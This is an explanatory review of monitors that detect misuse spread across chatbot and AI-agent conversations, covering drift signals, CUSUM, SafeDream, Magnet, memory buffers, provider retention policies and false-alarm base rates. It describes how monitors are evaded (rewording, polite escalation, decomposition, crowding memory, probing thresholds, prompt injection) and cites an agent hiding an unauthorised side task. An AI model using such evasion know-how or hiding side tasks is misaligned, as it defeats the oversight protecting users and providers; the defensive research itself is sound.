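The first signal is drift. A small language model converts the user's stated purpose into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for a summary of the current state of the conversation, and the monitor calculates how far apart the two are:

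drift = 1 − cos(angle between the two lists)

The result is 0 while the conversation stays on its opening subject and rises as the conversation moves away from it. Harmless conversations also change subject, so Mishra and colleagues don't let drift alone trigger an alarm.

The second signal tracks what the chatbot has disclosed. A program picks out the people, organisations and places in each answer and records which facts about them the chatbot has revealed. More sensitive facts add more to the score, and the score rises faster as a profile nears completion, so in the opening example the third answer would add more than the first. Repeating a question adds nothing because each fact counts only once, so this score is less likely than the nurse's permanent total to end up measuring how much somebody uses the service.

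The third signal is a decline in refusals, which suggests that the user's persistence is working. The monitor looks for words typical of a refusal or a hedge and fits a straight line to the results over the last few exchanges, which makes this the only signal with a time window.

Mishra and colleagues recommend decay for very long sessions but didn't test it. Their test conversations had only eight user messages each, too few for much to become outdated. They list decay among the open problems and warn that a short window could miss a person who comes up in the fifth exchange and again in the forty-fifth. They therefore give no figure for how many attacks would get through because of decay.

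The researchers combined the signals in two ways, with a weighted sum and with a small neural network. The network takes eight measurements per exchange, including the three signals, and learns from labelled examples what to carry forward and what to discard. For comparison, the researchers gave whole transcripts to GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and asked it for a verdict.

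To test all three, they generated 1,200 conversations, half of them harmful, and matched each harmful conversation with an innocent one of the same length on a similar topic. A program that only counted messages would therefore score 0.5 here, unlike on the CoSafe collection. The table gives the results on the 240 conversations held back for testing, with thresholds set on other conversations for 90% recall.

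| Method | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the three signals | 0.598 | 66.7% |
| Learned model | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| Language model reading the full transcript | 1.000 | 0% |

The weighted sum did badly because of one kind of attack. It scored 1.000 on attacks that wore down refusals and 0.985 on harmful tasks split into pieces, but only 0.159 on attempts to collect facts about a person, where it mostly ranked the innocent conversations as more dangerous. The innocent conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, while the attacks were about invented people. The program that picks out names found more of them in the innocent conversations, which misleadingly raised their scores.

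The learned model's 0.993 also overstates its ability to detect attacks. The test conversations reused a small stock of sentences, so Mishra and colleagues had a language model reword them and repeated the experiment. The learned model's AUROC fell to 0.829, and on split-up tasks it fell to 0.417, worse than guessing. They then left one kind of attack out of the training data and tested the model on that kind. When they left out attempts to collect facts about a person, its AUROC on those attacks was 0.000, meaning it ranked every attack below every innocent conversation.

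A model trained only on the reworded conversations did better on attacks written by people, reaching an AUROC of 0.919 on 750 of these and 222 real innocent chats. But the threshold chosen on the artificial data did not carry over. At that setting, the model flagged 1.8% of the innocent chats and caught 21% of the attacks, far fewer than an operator who had seen only the AUROC would have expected.

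Thresholds also shifted in the other direction. Mishra and colleagues trained a second version to ignore differences between kinds of attack, which made it more robust to rewording. After they added two more kinds of attack to its training, its recalculated threshold was so low that it flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats. When they set the threshold on those chats instead of on the artificial conversations, the false alarms disappeared and the model still caught every attack in the artificial test set. This is a sensible way to set a threshold, since every provider has plenty of ordinary traffic. But the false alarm rate of zero is optimistic, because they chose the threshold and counted the false alarms on the same chats.

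GPT-4o-mini kept its perfect score on the reworded conversations. Mishra and colleagues still treat it as an upper limit, not a practical monitor, because it takes one to three seconds, requires sending private transcripts to another company and gives one verdict for the whole session. They also object to its price, but that objection is weaker, since a million conversations would cost about $300 at their estimate of $0.0003 each.

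Stepping in before the end of a conversation would take more compute, because without a running score the model would need to reread the conversation after every message. It would read 36 messages in total for a conversation of eight, and 5,050 for a conversation of 100.

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can still misclassify it. Given full transcripts, Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, scored 0.996 on the reworded conversations but 0.695 on the attacks written by people. Qwen3Guard, another safety model, scored above 0.99 on both.

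### When to stop suspecting someone

A monitor that carries suspicion forward from earlier messages also needs a rule for clearing it. CUSUM clears it as soon as the score returns to zero. Mishra and colleagues suggest clearing a user only after risk has stayed low for some time. Waiting keeps small changes in risk from repeatedly flagging and clearing the same user.

Mishra and colleagues also suggest treating repeated scores just below the threshold as a warning, as banks do with deposits just below $10,000. The comparison is imperfect because a bank customer can look up the threshold and aim below it, while a chatbot user normally can't see a score. Someone who keeps landing near the threshold may have learned by trial and error where the monitor reacts, or may be a nurse whose work involves sensitive questions every day. They did not test either suggestion, so nobody knows how many such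 users the second one would flag. They also propose leaving the threshold out of any explanation of an alarm, to keep users from learning where it is.

*THRD* (2026) describes a stricter monitor. It gives earlier messages more weight when the current one looks mild, so a single harmless message can't cancel them out. Once it classifies a conversation as malicious, it refuses everything that follows. The stated reason is that later messages probably continue the same attack, and assessing them afresh would only give the attacker more chances. But this also means that a user flagged by mistake is refused for the rest of the conversation.

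Some deployed systems may already let one request affect the rest of a conversation. *The Violation State* (2026) studied a chatbot that also makes images. After a request raised a copyright problem, the chatbot refused 117 of 120 later image requests in the same sessions. The refusal rate was about the same in the first two minutes as after five minutes. The study concluded that the chatbot probably sets a flag for the session instead of keeping a score that decays. But the longest session lasted only about nine minutes after the trigger, so a slow decay would have looked the same. Only a new conversation ended the refusals, which is one reason to keep some memory between conversations.

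### Rewarding persistence without a running total

Corll's phrase-searching program passes messages between an application and a language model. It has to decide almost instantly, so it can't use another language model to assess the messages. Instead, it sorts the suspicious phrases it finds into categories and gives each user message a score.

Corll proved that averaging the message scores, even with more weight on recent messages, can't raise a conversation's score for persistence. The average also can't exceed the highest score in the conversation, so if no single message reaches the threshold, the average won't either, however long the user keeps trying. Corll wrote nine attacks by hand to check this. Five stayed below the threshold even though every user message in them contained a suspicious phrase.

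Corll's alternative starts from the highest-scoring message and adds to it:

score = peak + persistence + variety + bonuses

Persistence depends on the share of user messages that contain any suspicious phrase. Variety rises when the phrases come from different categories. The bonuses apply when scores climb over several messages in a row, or when the user keeps resending nearly the same request.

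Persistence is a share, so a long conversation doesn't automatically raise it. If one in ten of an innocent user's messages contains a suspicious phrase, the share is still one in ten after 1,000 messages. The Threshold Random Walk has the same advantage because it weighs failures against successes. The drawback of both is that innocent activity lowers the score. Corll's program missed 54 attacks, some of them for this reason. The peak never falls, so a phrase from the first message counts in full for the rest of the conversation.

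The program correctly flagged none of the 60 test conversations that contained one suspicious message among innocent ones, so the formula did distinguish persistent attempts from a single suspicious message. Most false alarms came from role-play, fiction and discussions of what AI can do, where innocent people use the same phrases as attackers.

But the program's recall of 90.8%, at a false-alarm rate of 1.20%, is sensitive to small changes in tuning. When Corll slightly increased the weight on persistence, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, while the false-alarm rate barely moved. This happened because many of the artificial attacks had exactly the same score and crossed the threshold together. Real attacks would presumably vary more, so a small adjustment would be unlikely to raise recall as much.

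The two collections on which the program's recall was zero contain attacks in innocuous language. SafeMTData contains conversations that lead gradually towards a harmful subject, and the other contains attempts at social engineering (manipulating people into giving something away). No message contained a listed phrase, so every message scored zero, and both the new formula and the average had only zeros to combine.

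Corll left these collections out of the main results because phrase-matching was not meant to catch such attacks. That describes the program fairly, but Mishra and colleagues define the problem as harm that no single message reveals, and by that definition the excluded attacks are typical examples.

### CUSUM on a chatbot's internal activity

SafeDream, the detector built by Yan and colleagues, reads the chatbot's hidden state before the chatbot answers, rather than looking for phrases. The hidden state is the set of numbers that the model has computed internally while processing the conversation. SafeDream reduces 3,584 of these numbers to 69, five of which measure patterns that earlier research had linked to refusing harmful requests. A small network then uses the 69 numbers to estimate how likely the chatbot is to comply with a harmful request.

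SafeDream converts each estimate into evidence on a logarithmic scale, subtracts the average for innocent conversations (the allowance), and adds the result to a CUSUM score.

If the score is high but below the threshold, SafeDream runs a simulation instead of waiting for more messages. Another small network predicts how the chatbot's internal state would change over the next few messages if the user continued like the attackers in the training data, and how it would change if the user continued like the innocent users. A large gap between the two predictions means the chatbot is vulnerable at this point, so SafeDream raises the alarm early.

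On three test collections, SafeDream's AUROC was between 0.908 and 0.915, its recall between 89% and 92%, and its false-alarm rate between 6.6% and 8.0%. Its warning came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 messages before the chatbot's first harmful answer. Yan and colleagues then removed one part of SafeDream at a time and repeated the test on the largest collection.

| Version | Recall | False-alarm rate | Average warning, in messages |
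|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| Simulating only attacks | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |
| Without the refusal measurements | 78.8% | 15.5% | 0.33 |

Here CUSUM lowered recall and delayed the warning, although adding up weak evidence might be expected to raise recall. It also removed over 40% of the false alarms. The detector needed more evidence before raising an alarm, much as it would with a higher threshold. Removing the refusal measurements made every figure worse, so the quality of each estimate mattered more than the method of adding them up.

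The order of the messages also mattered. SafeDream's AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.633 when the researchers shuffled them, and a version that treated every message independently scored 0.517, close to guessing. The five ordinary filters also judged messages independently, but they scored between 0.650 and 0.818 on the same collection. Yan and colleagues therefore go too far in taking these drops as proof that single messages don't contain enough information.

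SafeDream's allowance may cause false alarms in long conversations. With Itkin's halfway allowance, innocent activity lowers the score. SafeDream subtracts only the innocent average, so an innocent message is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Because the score can't go below zero, the random increases build up. If a typical step is 1 in either direction, an innocent conversation's score will average about 1.3 after five messages and 7.4 after 100. Most of the test conversations had five to nine messages, too few to show the effect.

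Yan and colleagues counted the chatbot as having given in at the first answer that at least two of three automatic classifiers labeled harmful. By that standard, SafeDream's alarms came 1.11 messages early on average. With one classifier as the standard instead of two, the same alarms came 1.53 messages late on average. SafeDream still did better than its four rivals in that comparison, but whether it warns before the harm depends on how harm is defined.

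SafeDream needs access to the chatbot's hidden state, so usually only the company that runs the model can use it. Yan and colleagues tested it on a single chatbot, and say it would need new measurements for another chatbot and might need retraining for new kinds of attack.

### Observed facts and estimated harm

The disagreement among those classifiers has no counterpart in port scanning or cash structuring. Anyone who reads the records will find the same facts, such as whether a connection succeeded or whether a cash deposit was $9,900. Defenders can still misinterpret those facts, as happened with TRW when innocent users tried to reach laptops that were switched off, but the records themselves are right. A conversation monitor adds up scores that another program has estimated from the text, because it has no such record of harm to work from.

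Adding up estimates works well when the errors are random. In the CUSUM example, each of the offender's messages should get a suspicion score of 0.2. If the scoring program instead gives a random half of them 0 and the other half 0.4, the average is still 0.2. That exceeds the allowance of 0.1, so CUSUM will eventually raise the alarm.

Suppose instead that the program makes the same mistake every time and gives each message 0.05, the nurse's score. CUSUM then stays near zero. If the program scores harmful and innocent messages alike, D in the formula for detection delay is 0 and the delay is infinite. A longer memory or a better formula for combining the scores can't help, because the scores contain no evidence of harm to add up.

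*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found this failure in practice. It tested a CUSUM monitor on 6,000 conversations in which attackers kept individual messages polite. The attacker succeeded in 2,526 of them. The monitor caught 12.11% of those and flagged 15.1% of the rest, which is about 306 correct alarms and 523 false ones. Flagging conversations at random would have done slightly better. The study seems to have counted an alarm as false whenever the chatbot resisted the attack, so some of the 523 may have been for attacks that failed, but catching 12.11% of successful attacks is poor either way.

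One scoring program can miss every attack in a collection while another catches most of them. Corll's phrase-matcher and SafeDream both combine evidence across messages, but the phrase-matcher detected too little evidence in SafeMTData to flag any attacks. In a separate experiment, SafeDream caught 89.7% of the attacks in that collection, with a false-alarm rate of 8.0%.

Estimates, unlike facts, also depend on wording. A connection to a closed port fails however the scanner attempts it, but rewording the test conversations lowered the AUROC of Mishra and colleagues' learned model by 0.16. Their refusal signal has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its keyword method and Llama Guard 3 agreed on only 11.5% of 200 excerpts, so at least one was not measuring what the researchers wanted.

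A monitor that is itself a language model has a further problem, because it reads text that the attacker wrote. *Breaking the Assumptions* raises the possibility that the conversation could manipulate the monitor as well as the chatbot. Banks don't have this problem with cash deposits, which can't persuade the software to ignore them.

These limits may explain why accumulation sometimes adds little to a system with several defences. *CivicShield* (2026) simulated a government chatbot with several layers of detection. The layer that accumulated evidence over a conversation mainly strengthened alarms that other layers had already raised, and it was the only layer to catch the attack in just 0.3% of scenarios. But many of the scenarios came from collections of single-message attacks, which gave that layer little to accumulate.

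### Finding the moment of harm

AI agents, which are language models that can send email, run programs and use other tools, give a monitor more to observe than chatbots do. For example, an agent's log records which emails the agent sent and when, so the monitor only has to estimate whether sending them was harmful.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Most earlier tests measured only whether a monitor flagged a harmful transcript. The three Oxford researchers also measured whether its first flag came at a useful moment, meaning within a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one 72-message transcript, the window opens when the agent sets out to send a phishing email and closes more than 40 messages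 later, when it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker.

The table shows how four monitors, all running on the language model Gemma 4, performed on decomposition attacks. Each monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 10%. The last column gives the share of harmful transcripts first flagged inside the window.

| What the monitor read and judged | AUROC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
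| Latest message, for the agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, for its overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first model picked from the conversation | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

Even the monitor with no memory caught 78% of the attacks, because the agent's actions often looked suspicious when the user's requests seemed harmless. Reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed attacks from 22% to about 4%.

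The monitor with the best AUROC was the worst at identifying where in the conversation the harm occurred. Nearly all of the badly timed flags were too early, and many were on preparatory steps. Stopping the agent at an early flag can prevent harm if the user is an attacker, but it will also interrupt innocent people doing similar work, because the evidence against both is much the same at that stage. For one of 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues examined, the conversation up to that point contained nothing harmful.

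Some of the poor timing may come from the labels. A language model chose the point at which each window on decomposition attacks opened, and when a different model repeated the job on 40 transcripts, the two picked the same message in only 27. Counting flags up to four messages early as well timed raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points. The researchers picked the thresholds for the last column on the test data itself, which made the monitors look better. When they picked thresholds on separate data, the share fell by about 12 points on average. A single language model wrote nearly all of the agents' work, and the main test did not include attackers who adapt to the monitor.

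The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The user is innocent, so a monitor that judged the overall intent of the conversation did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.521. A monitor that read the same text but judged the agent's latest action scored 0.985. On decomposition attacks, judging the latest action instead of overall intent lowered the AUROC by only 0.008.

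Even the monitors that judged actions often flagged transcripts in which the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm followed. With most of the language models they tried, these monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of the copies, apparently because the refused request sounded harmful.

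Pramod and colleagues count those flags as false alarms. That is right for a monitor meant to stop the agent, because the agent has already stopped itself. For a monitor that judges the user, a refused request is still evidence about the user, just as a failed connection is evidence about a scanner. A refusal is also closer to an observed fact than most of what a conversation contains, although it depends on the chatbot's judgement, and chatbots also refuse innocent requests.

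## AI monitors that remember across conversations

A single refusal is weak evidence about a user. Refusals on the same harmful subject in ten separate conversations would be much stronger evidence, but a monitor that resets with each conversation never combines them. Its window is a single conversation, so every message counts until the conversation ends and none counts afterward. If the threshold is 5, a user whose score has reached 4 is back at 0 in the next chat.

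A bank's daily total also resets, but customers can't choose when, whereas chatbot users can start a new conversation whenever they like. Most users do so because they have changed the subject, so a monitor can't treat a new conversation as suspicious.

The chatbot usually has no memory of earlier conversations either. Isak and Dressman tested nine AI models on two harmful projects, counting an attempt as successful if it obtained at least half of what the project required. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when the requests came in one message, 26% when they were spread over one conversation and 37.4% when they were split across separate conversations. Success rates did not rise in this order for every model.

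The simplest remedy would be to carry the user's score over from one conversation to the next, but the monitor couldn't then reassess an earlier message if a later request revealed its purpose. It would have only the score the message received, such as 0.05, and no record of what it said. Researchers have therefore tried keeping some of the messages themselves, or a list of what the user has obtained.

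### The latest queries or the most suspicious ones

Brown and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which of a user's past queries to keep. A recent-query window keeps the latest ones, up to the number a classifier can read at once. Their alternative, a buffer, scores each query as it arrives and keeps the highest-scoring ones regardless of age, much as Spice kept unusual packets for longer. A language model then reads the stored queries together and decides whether the user is harmful.

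The window worked well when much of a user's traffic was harmful, but badly when most of it was harmless, because newer queries pushed the harmful ones out. The buffer replaces a harmful query only with one that looks more harmful.

To test the buffer, the researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 past queries each. The harmful queries were fragments of dangerous questions that well-guarded models refuse to answer. The harmless ones were fragments of questions on similar subjects that those models do answer, so they were harder to tell from the harmful ones than everyday chat would be.

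They used two models from Meta. Llama Guard 3, which they had retrained on examples of these attacks, had an AUROC of 0.76 when it classified single queries and 0.79 when it classified users from their buffers. Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. Even with the buffer, large amounts of harmless traffic significantly raised the false-alarm rate for every classifier they tried.

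In each pair, one figure is for ranking queries and the other is for ranking users, so they do not measure quite the same thing. A user's history offers far more evidence than a single query, so 0.03 is a small gain. The larger model's gain of 0.15 suggests that the buffer is most useful to a model that can work out how the stored queries fit together.

Both models date from 2024, and Pramod and colleagues list Llama Guard 4, a 2025 successor to the smaller one. A current model may make better use of the same buffer, but Brown and colleagues' figures can't show how much better. Pramod and colleagues' newer benchmark can't show this either, because each of its cases is a single transcript.

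Like the permanent total, the buffer accumulates the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier mistakenly gives a high score to 1% of the nurse's queries, her buffer will probably contain no mistakes after 10 queries but about four after 400, and asking ordinary questions will never remove them. Her main protection is that the model making the final judgement reads the queries themselves and may recognise them as a nurse's.

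### A few messages or the full record

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that a model did better when given only part of what a user had written than when given all of it. A provider might otherwise give the model everything, since recent language models can read very long texts.

The test has two sets, each with 54 artificial scenarios and about 1,100 sessions. In each set, 26 scenarios are attacks spread over several sessions, 14 are ordinary work and 14 are innocent work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals. Every scenario involves one of seven imaginary AI agents, such as a customer-support assistant, and each agent has a written policy on what it must not do. An attack counts as harmful because it breaks that policy, which avoids some of the disagreement about harm that affected SafeDream's results. If a monitor withdraws an alarm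 because a later message explains the activity away, it gets no credit for that alarm, since the explanation may come from the attacker.

Azarafrooz gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 three views of each scenario: each session separately, every message from all the sessions in order, or only the contents of a bounded memory. The memory holds a few dozen messages and drops the least unusual ones when it runs out of space.

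In the first set, every attack included at least one session that looked harmful by itself. For the second set, Azarafrooz had another model reword those sessions to make them less obvious. Both sets contained the same innocent scenarios.

| What the model read | Attacks found, first set | Attacks found, reworded set | False alarms on innocent work resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 (64%) |
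| Every message from all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| The bounded memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The model that read each session separately found the attacks in the first set without memory, but it raised the most false alarms. It also flagged 3 of the 14 scenarios of ordinary work, while the other two methods flagged none. An average scenario has about 20 sessions, and each gave this method another chance to raise a false alarm.

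When given the full record, the model seems to have overlooked a few harmful messages among many routine ones. Lack of room wasn't the problem, because even the longest record took up only about 15% of what the model could read. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hills and colleagues (2026), who studied an AI agent that hid an unauthorised side task across several changes to a program. Monitors that just saw more history missed the task, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it.

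The bounded memory's lead on the reworded set came mostly from attacks that still contained a suspicious session. Of the 14 such attacks, the bounded memory found 13 and the full record found 8. In the other 12 attacks, the rewording had left no session that looked harmful by itself, and the bounded memory found 6 while the full record found 5. These results suggest that the bounded memory was good at retaining suspicious messages but hardly better than the full record at recognising harm that appears only when sessions are read together.

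All of these numbers are small. Azarafrooz warns that the margins of error are wider than most of the differences, and the results come from a single family of models, using instructions that nobody had tried to improve. Azarafrooz works for a company, Intrinsec AI, and released the test scenarios but not the code for the bounded memory, so other researchers can repeat only part of the experiment.

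### Recording what the user has obtained

A monitor that stores only the most suspicious messages has to keep or drop each one as it arrives. Isak and Dressman argue that this is too early to judge a message's importance when someone has split a harmful project into parts. Ordinary-looking code may become significant only when the same user obtains something else weeks later, and by then the monitor may have dropped the code.

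Their monitor, Magnet, therefore starts from a list. Experts choose the harmful projects they are worried about and write down the components that each one requires. After every session, a language model reads the chatbot's answers and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then combines the marks from all of the user's sessions with the logical operation OR, which gives 1 if any of its inputs is 1:

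V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Here v₁ to vₙ are the marks from the user's n sessions, and V is the user's overall record. Suppose a project has four components, and a user obtains the first in one session, the third in another and the first again in a later one. The record is 1000 OR 0010 OR 1000, which is 1010, so the user has obtained two of the four components. Magnet flags the user when the record contains a large enough share of any project's components.

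Repetition adds nothing to the record, so the nurse could ask about drug doses every day and gain at most one mark. Unrelated conversations add nothing either. But Magnet never removes a mark, so neither waiting nor good behaviour clears the record.

Magnet reads the chatbot's answers because users can disguise their requests. A user can claim to be a student or a film-maker, but what the chatbot hands over is the same whatever the excuse. Azarafrooz argues for reading the requests instead. An attacker's goal shapes the request, the request shapes what the AI agent does, and the agent's actions leave traces in a log. Each step can lose information about the goal but can't add any:

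I(goal; request) ≥ I(goal; action) ≥ I(goal; log)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality is correct if the goal affects the later steps only through the request, but it assumes a reader that uses all the available information. In Azarafrooz's own experiment, the model found more attacks with the bounded memory than with the full record, even though the bounded memory contains only part of that record and so can't hold more information about the goal. A real monitor may likewise recognise a harmful component in an answer more easily than a harmful purpose in a carefully worded request. Isak and Dressman suggest tracking purpose as well, but as a separate signal.

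The researchers tested Magnet on 336 scenarios against two alternatives. One judged each session separately. The other used a compressed history: it kept the messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks and used a language model to give a single verdict on them. This second alternative was the researchers' own version of Azarafrooz's approach. It kept fewer messages and ranked them differently, so the comparison doesn't directly test the original.

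Isak and Dressman summarise the results with F1, which combines recall and precision. Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 100% for a perfect detector, and it is low if either precision or recall is low.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
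| Separate sessions | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |

Monitors with either kind of memory found far more attacks than monitors that judged sessions separately. Magnet's lead over the compressed history is much less certain. The percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 innocent cases, in which Magnet found 126 attacks and the compressed history found 121, and a different sample could easily have reversed that lead.

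F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test, which is why Pramod and colleagues chose not to use it. With attacks making up half the test, the percentages imply that Magnet raised 6 false alarms and the separate-session detector raised 3. If those rates held on a service where one user in 1,000 was an attacker, Magnet's F1 would fall to about 4%, and the separate-session detector's would be slightly higher. However, these false-alarm counts are too small to support a firm ranking.

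Isak and Dressman also tested attackers who tried to crowd evidence out of the compressed history. In the hardest version of this attack, the compressed history's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Adding innocent sessions made little difference to any of the three detectors, although Isak and Dressman say in their introduction that doing so weakened the compressed history.

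The evidence for Magnet covers only phishing and improvised incendiary devices. Isak and Dressman assumed that the attacker would not adapt, for example by using several accounts. An expert has to list a project's components in advance, so Magnet can't detect a kind of attack nobody has thought of. The researchers also designed the test attacks, so their list of components may fit those attacks better than it would fit attacks designed by someone else.

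The Magnet paper reports no test on innocent accounts with long histories. Its innocent cases came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and from failed attacks. The failed attacks are a useful check that Magnet responds to what a user has obtained rather than what the user wanted, but they can't show what happens to an ordinary customer over several years.

That matters because a record without decay can only grow. Suppose a project has five components, Magnet flags a user who has three, and each conversation has a one-in-1,000 chance of adding any given component for an innocent reason. The chance that Magnet has flagged an innocent user is less than 1% after 100 conversations and 74% after 1,000. These numbers are invented, and a real user's conversations aren't independent of each other, but any rate above zero would eventually make a false flag likely. A provider that monitored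 for many projects would reach that point sooner.

Dating each mark might help a reviewer distinguish a user who collected three components in a week from one who came across them over four years. The provider could also use the dates to let the oldest marks fade, but that would bring back decay and its weakness against patient attackers.

### What AI providers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI both judge accounts as well as single conversations, and Anthropic has described a method in more detail. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains how the company watched for misuse when it first let its model Claude operate a computer. In one example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and it's impossible to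 tell which from a single request.

Their system first has a language model briefly summarize each interaction. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern and any possible harm, citing particular interactions as evidence. If a reviewer thinks the report describes a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others before the company takes action.

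Unlike Magnet, this system doesn't need a complete list of harms. Sumers and colleagues told the model to report anything clearly harmful, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which their instructions hadn't specifically covered. But a summary may leave out a detail that becomes important later.

Anthropic's staff checked a sample of the first-stage summaries against the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. Those are good scores, but at that rate about eight summaries in a report based on 200 would be too inaccurate. The check did not measure how many harmful users the system found. Sumers and colleagues measured precision and recall against reviewers' judgements but did not publish the figures.

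By August 2025, Anthropic was also using the method to look for harmful cyber activity, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The company compares account activity with typical usage to find signs such as sudden spikes, and it can warn users or close their accounts.

OpenAI relies on human reviewers to interpret behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff then review it alongside the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour. If they ban an account, OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

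OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT itself can consult when a serious risk arises. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time, so an old crisis doesn't affect a user's conversations forever. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

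In OpenAI's tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses rose by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting levels, so the 52% could mean a rise from 20% to about 30% or from 60% to about 91%. It also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

A provider can compare conversations only if it has kept something from them. Many business customers had zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider discarded their prompts and the model's answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its safety systems for these customers judged each interaction individually. Those systems therefore had the shortest possible monitoring window, on accounts that may carry many people's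 traffic.

In June 2026 Anthropic ended that arrangement for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. The company then deletes them unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires otherwise.

Customers objected, and on 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that under the new system, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software searches "a rolling window of traffic" for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The alerts go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

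OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. It looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem, not the text. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists it as an option for customers with zero data retention. For other business customers using its API, OpenAI normally keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

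None of these announcements includes a recall or false-alarm rate for monitoring across conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but not specifically for 30 days. FinCEN could tell banks to look for structuring over longer periods without giving a number of days. AI providers have less freedom because customers need to know how long their data will be held. But a monitor can retain information beyond the published period by keeping a score or summary after the conversation is gone, and Anthropic does not explain in its retention policy whether its monitors do this.

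## What a longer memory costs: false alarms, storage and privacy

A longer memory gives a monitor more evidence about patient attackers, but also more chances to flag innocent users. Because nearly everyone on a large service is innocent, even an accurate monitor can flag mostly innocent people. Axelsson (2000) worked out how severe this problem is for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

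### Why most flags are wrong

Most flags for rare behaviour are wrong, as they are for cash deposits just below the reporting threshold. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is judging the result by the test's accuracy and forgetting how rare the disease is.

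Suppose that an AI provider has 1,000,000 accounts and that attackers use 100 of them. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 90 of the attackers' accounts and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones:

share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Even if the monitor caught all 100 attackers, only 1% of its flags would still be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could flag only about one in 11,000 innocent accounts.

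Axelsson's example was a small office network that logs a million entries a day and has two break-ins a day, each affecting ten entries. Even a detector that flagged all 20 of those entries would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

A person reviews these alarms, and Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep taking them seriously. Research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. Nobody had tested this in computer security, but if it holds there, false alarms also lower recall in practice, because a tired reviewer dismisses some of the 90 correct flags along with the false ones.

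The 1% in the example covers a single check of each account, but a monitor with a long memory checks the same accounts again as new messages arrive. With monthly checks at the same rate, reviewers would receive about 120,000 false flags a year. If the errors were independent, the monitor would flag about 114,000 different people, or 11% of innocent users. It would more likely flag the nurse and others like her repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but each would be under suspicion for much of the year.

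A second, more careful review can remove most of the false flags. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirm 1% of the false ones, 81 attackers and about 100 innocent users remain flagged, so 45% of the remaining flags are correct. The review also misses nine of the flagged attackers, and at ten minutes per account it takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

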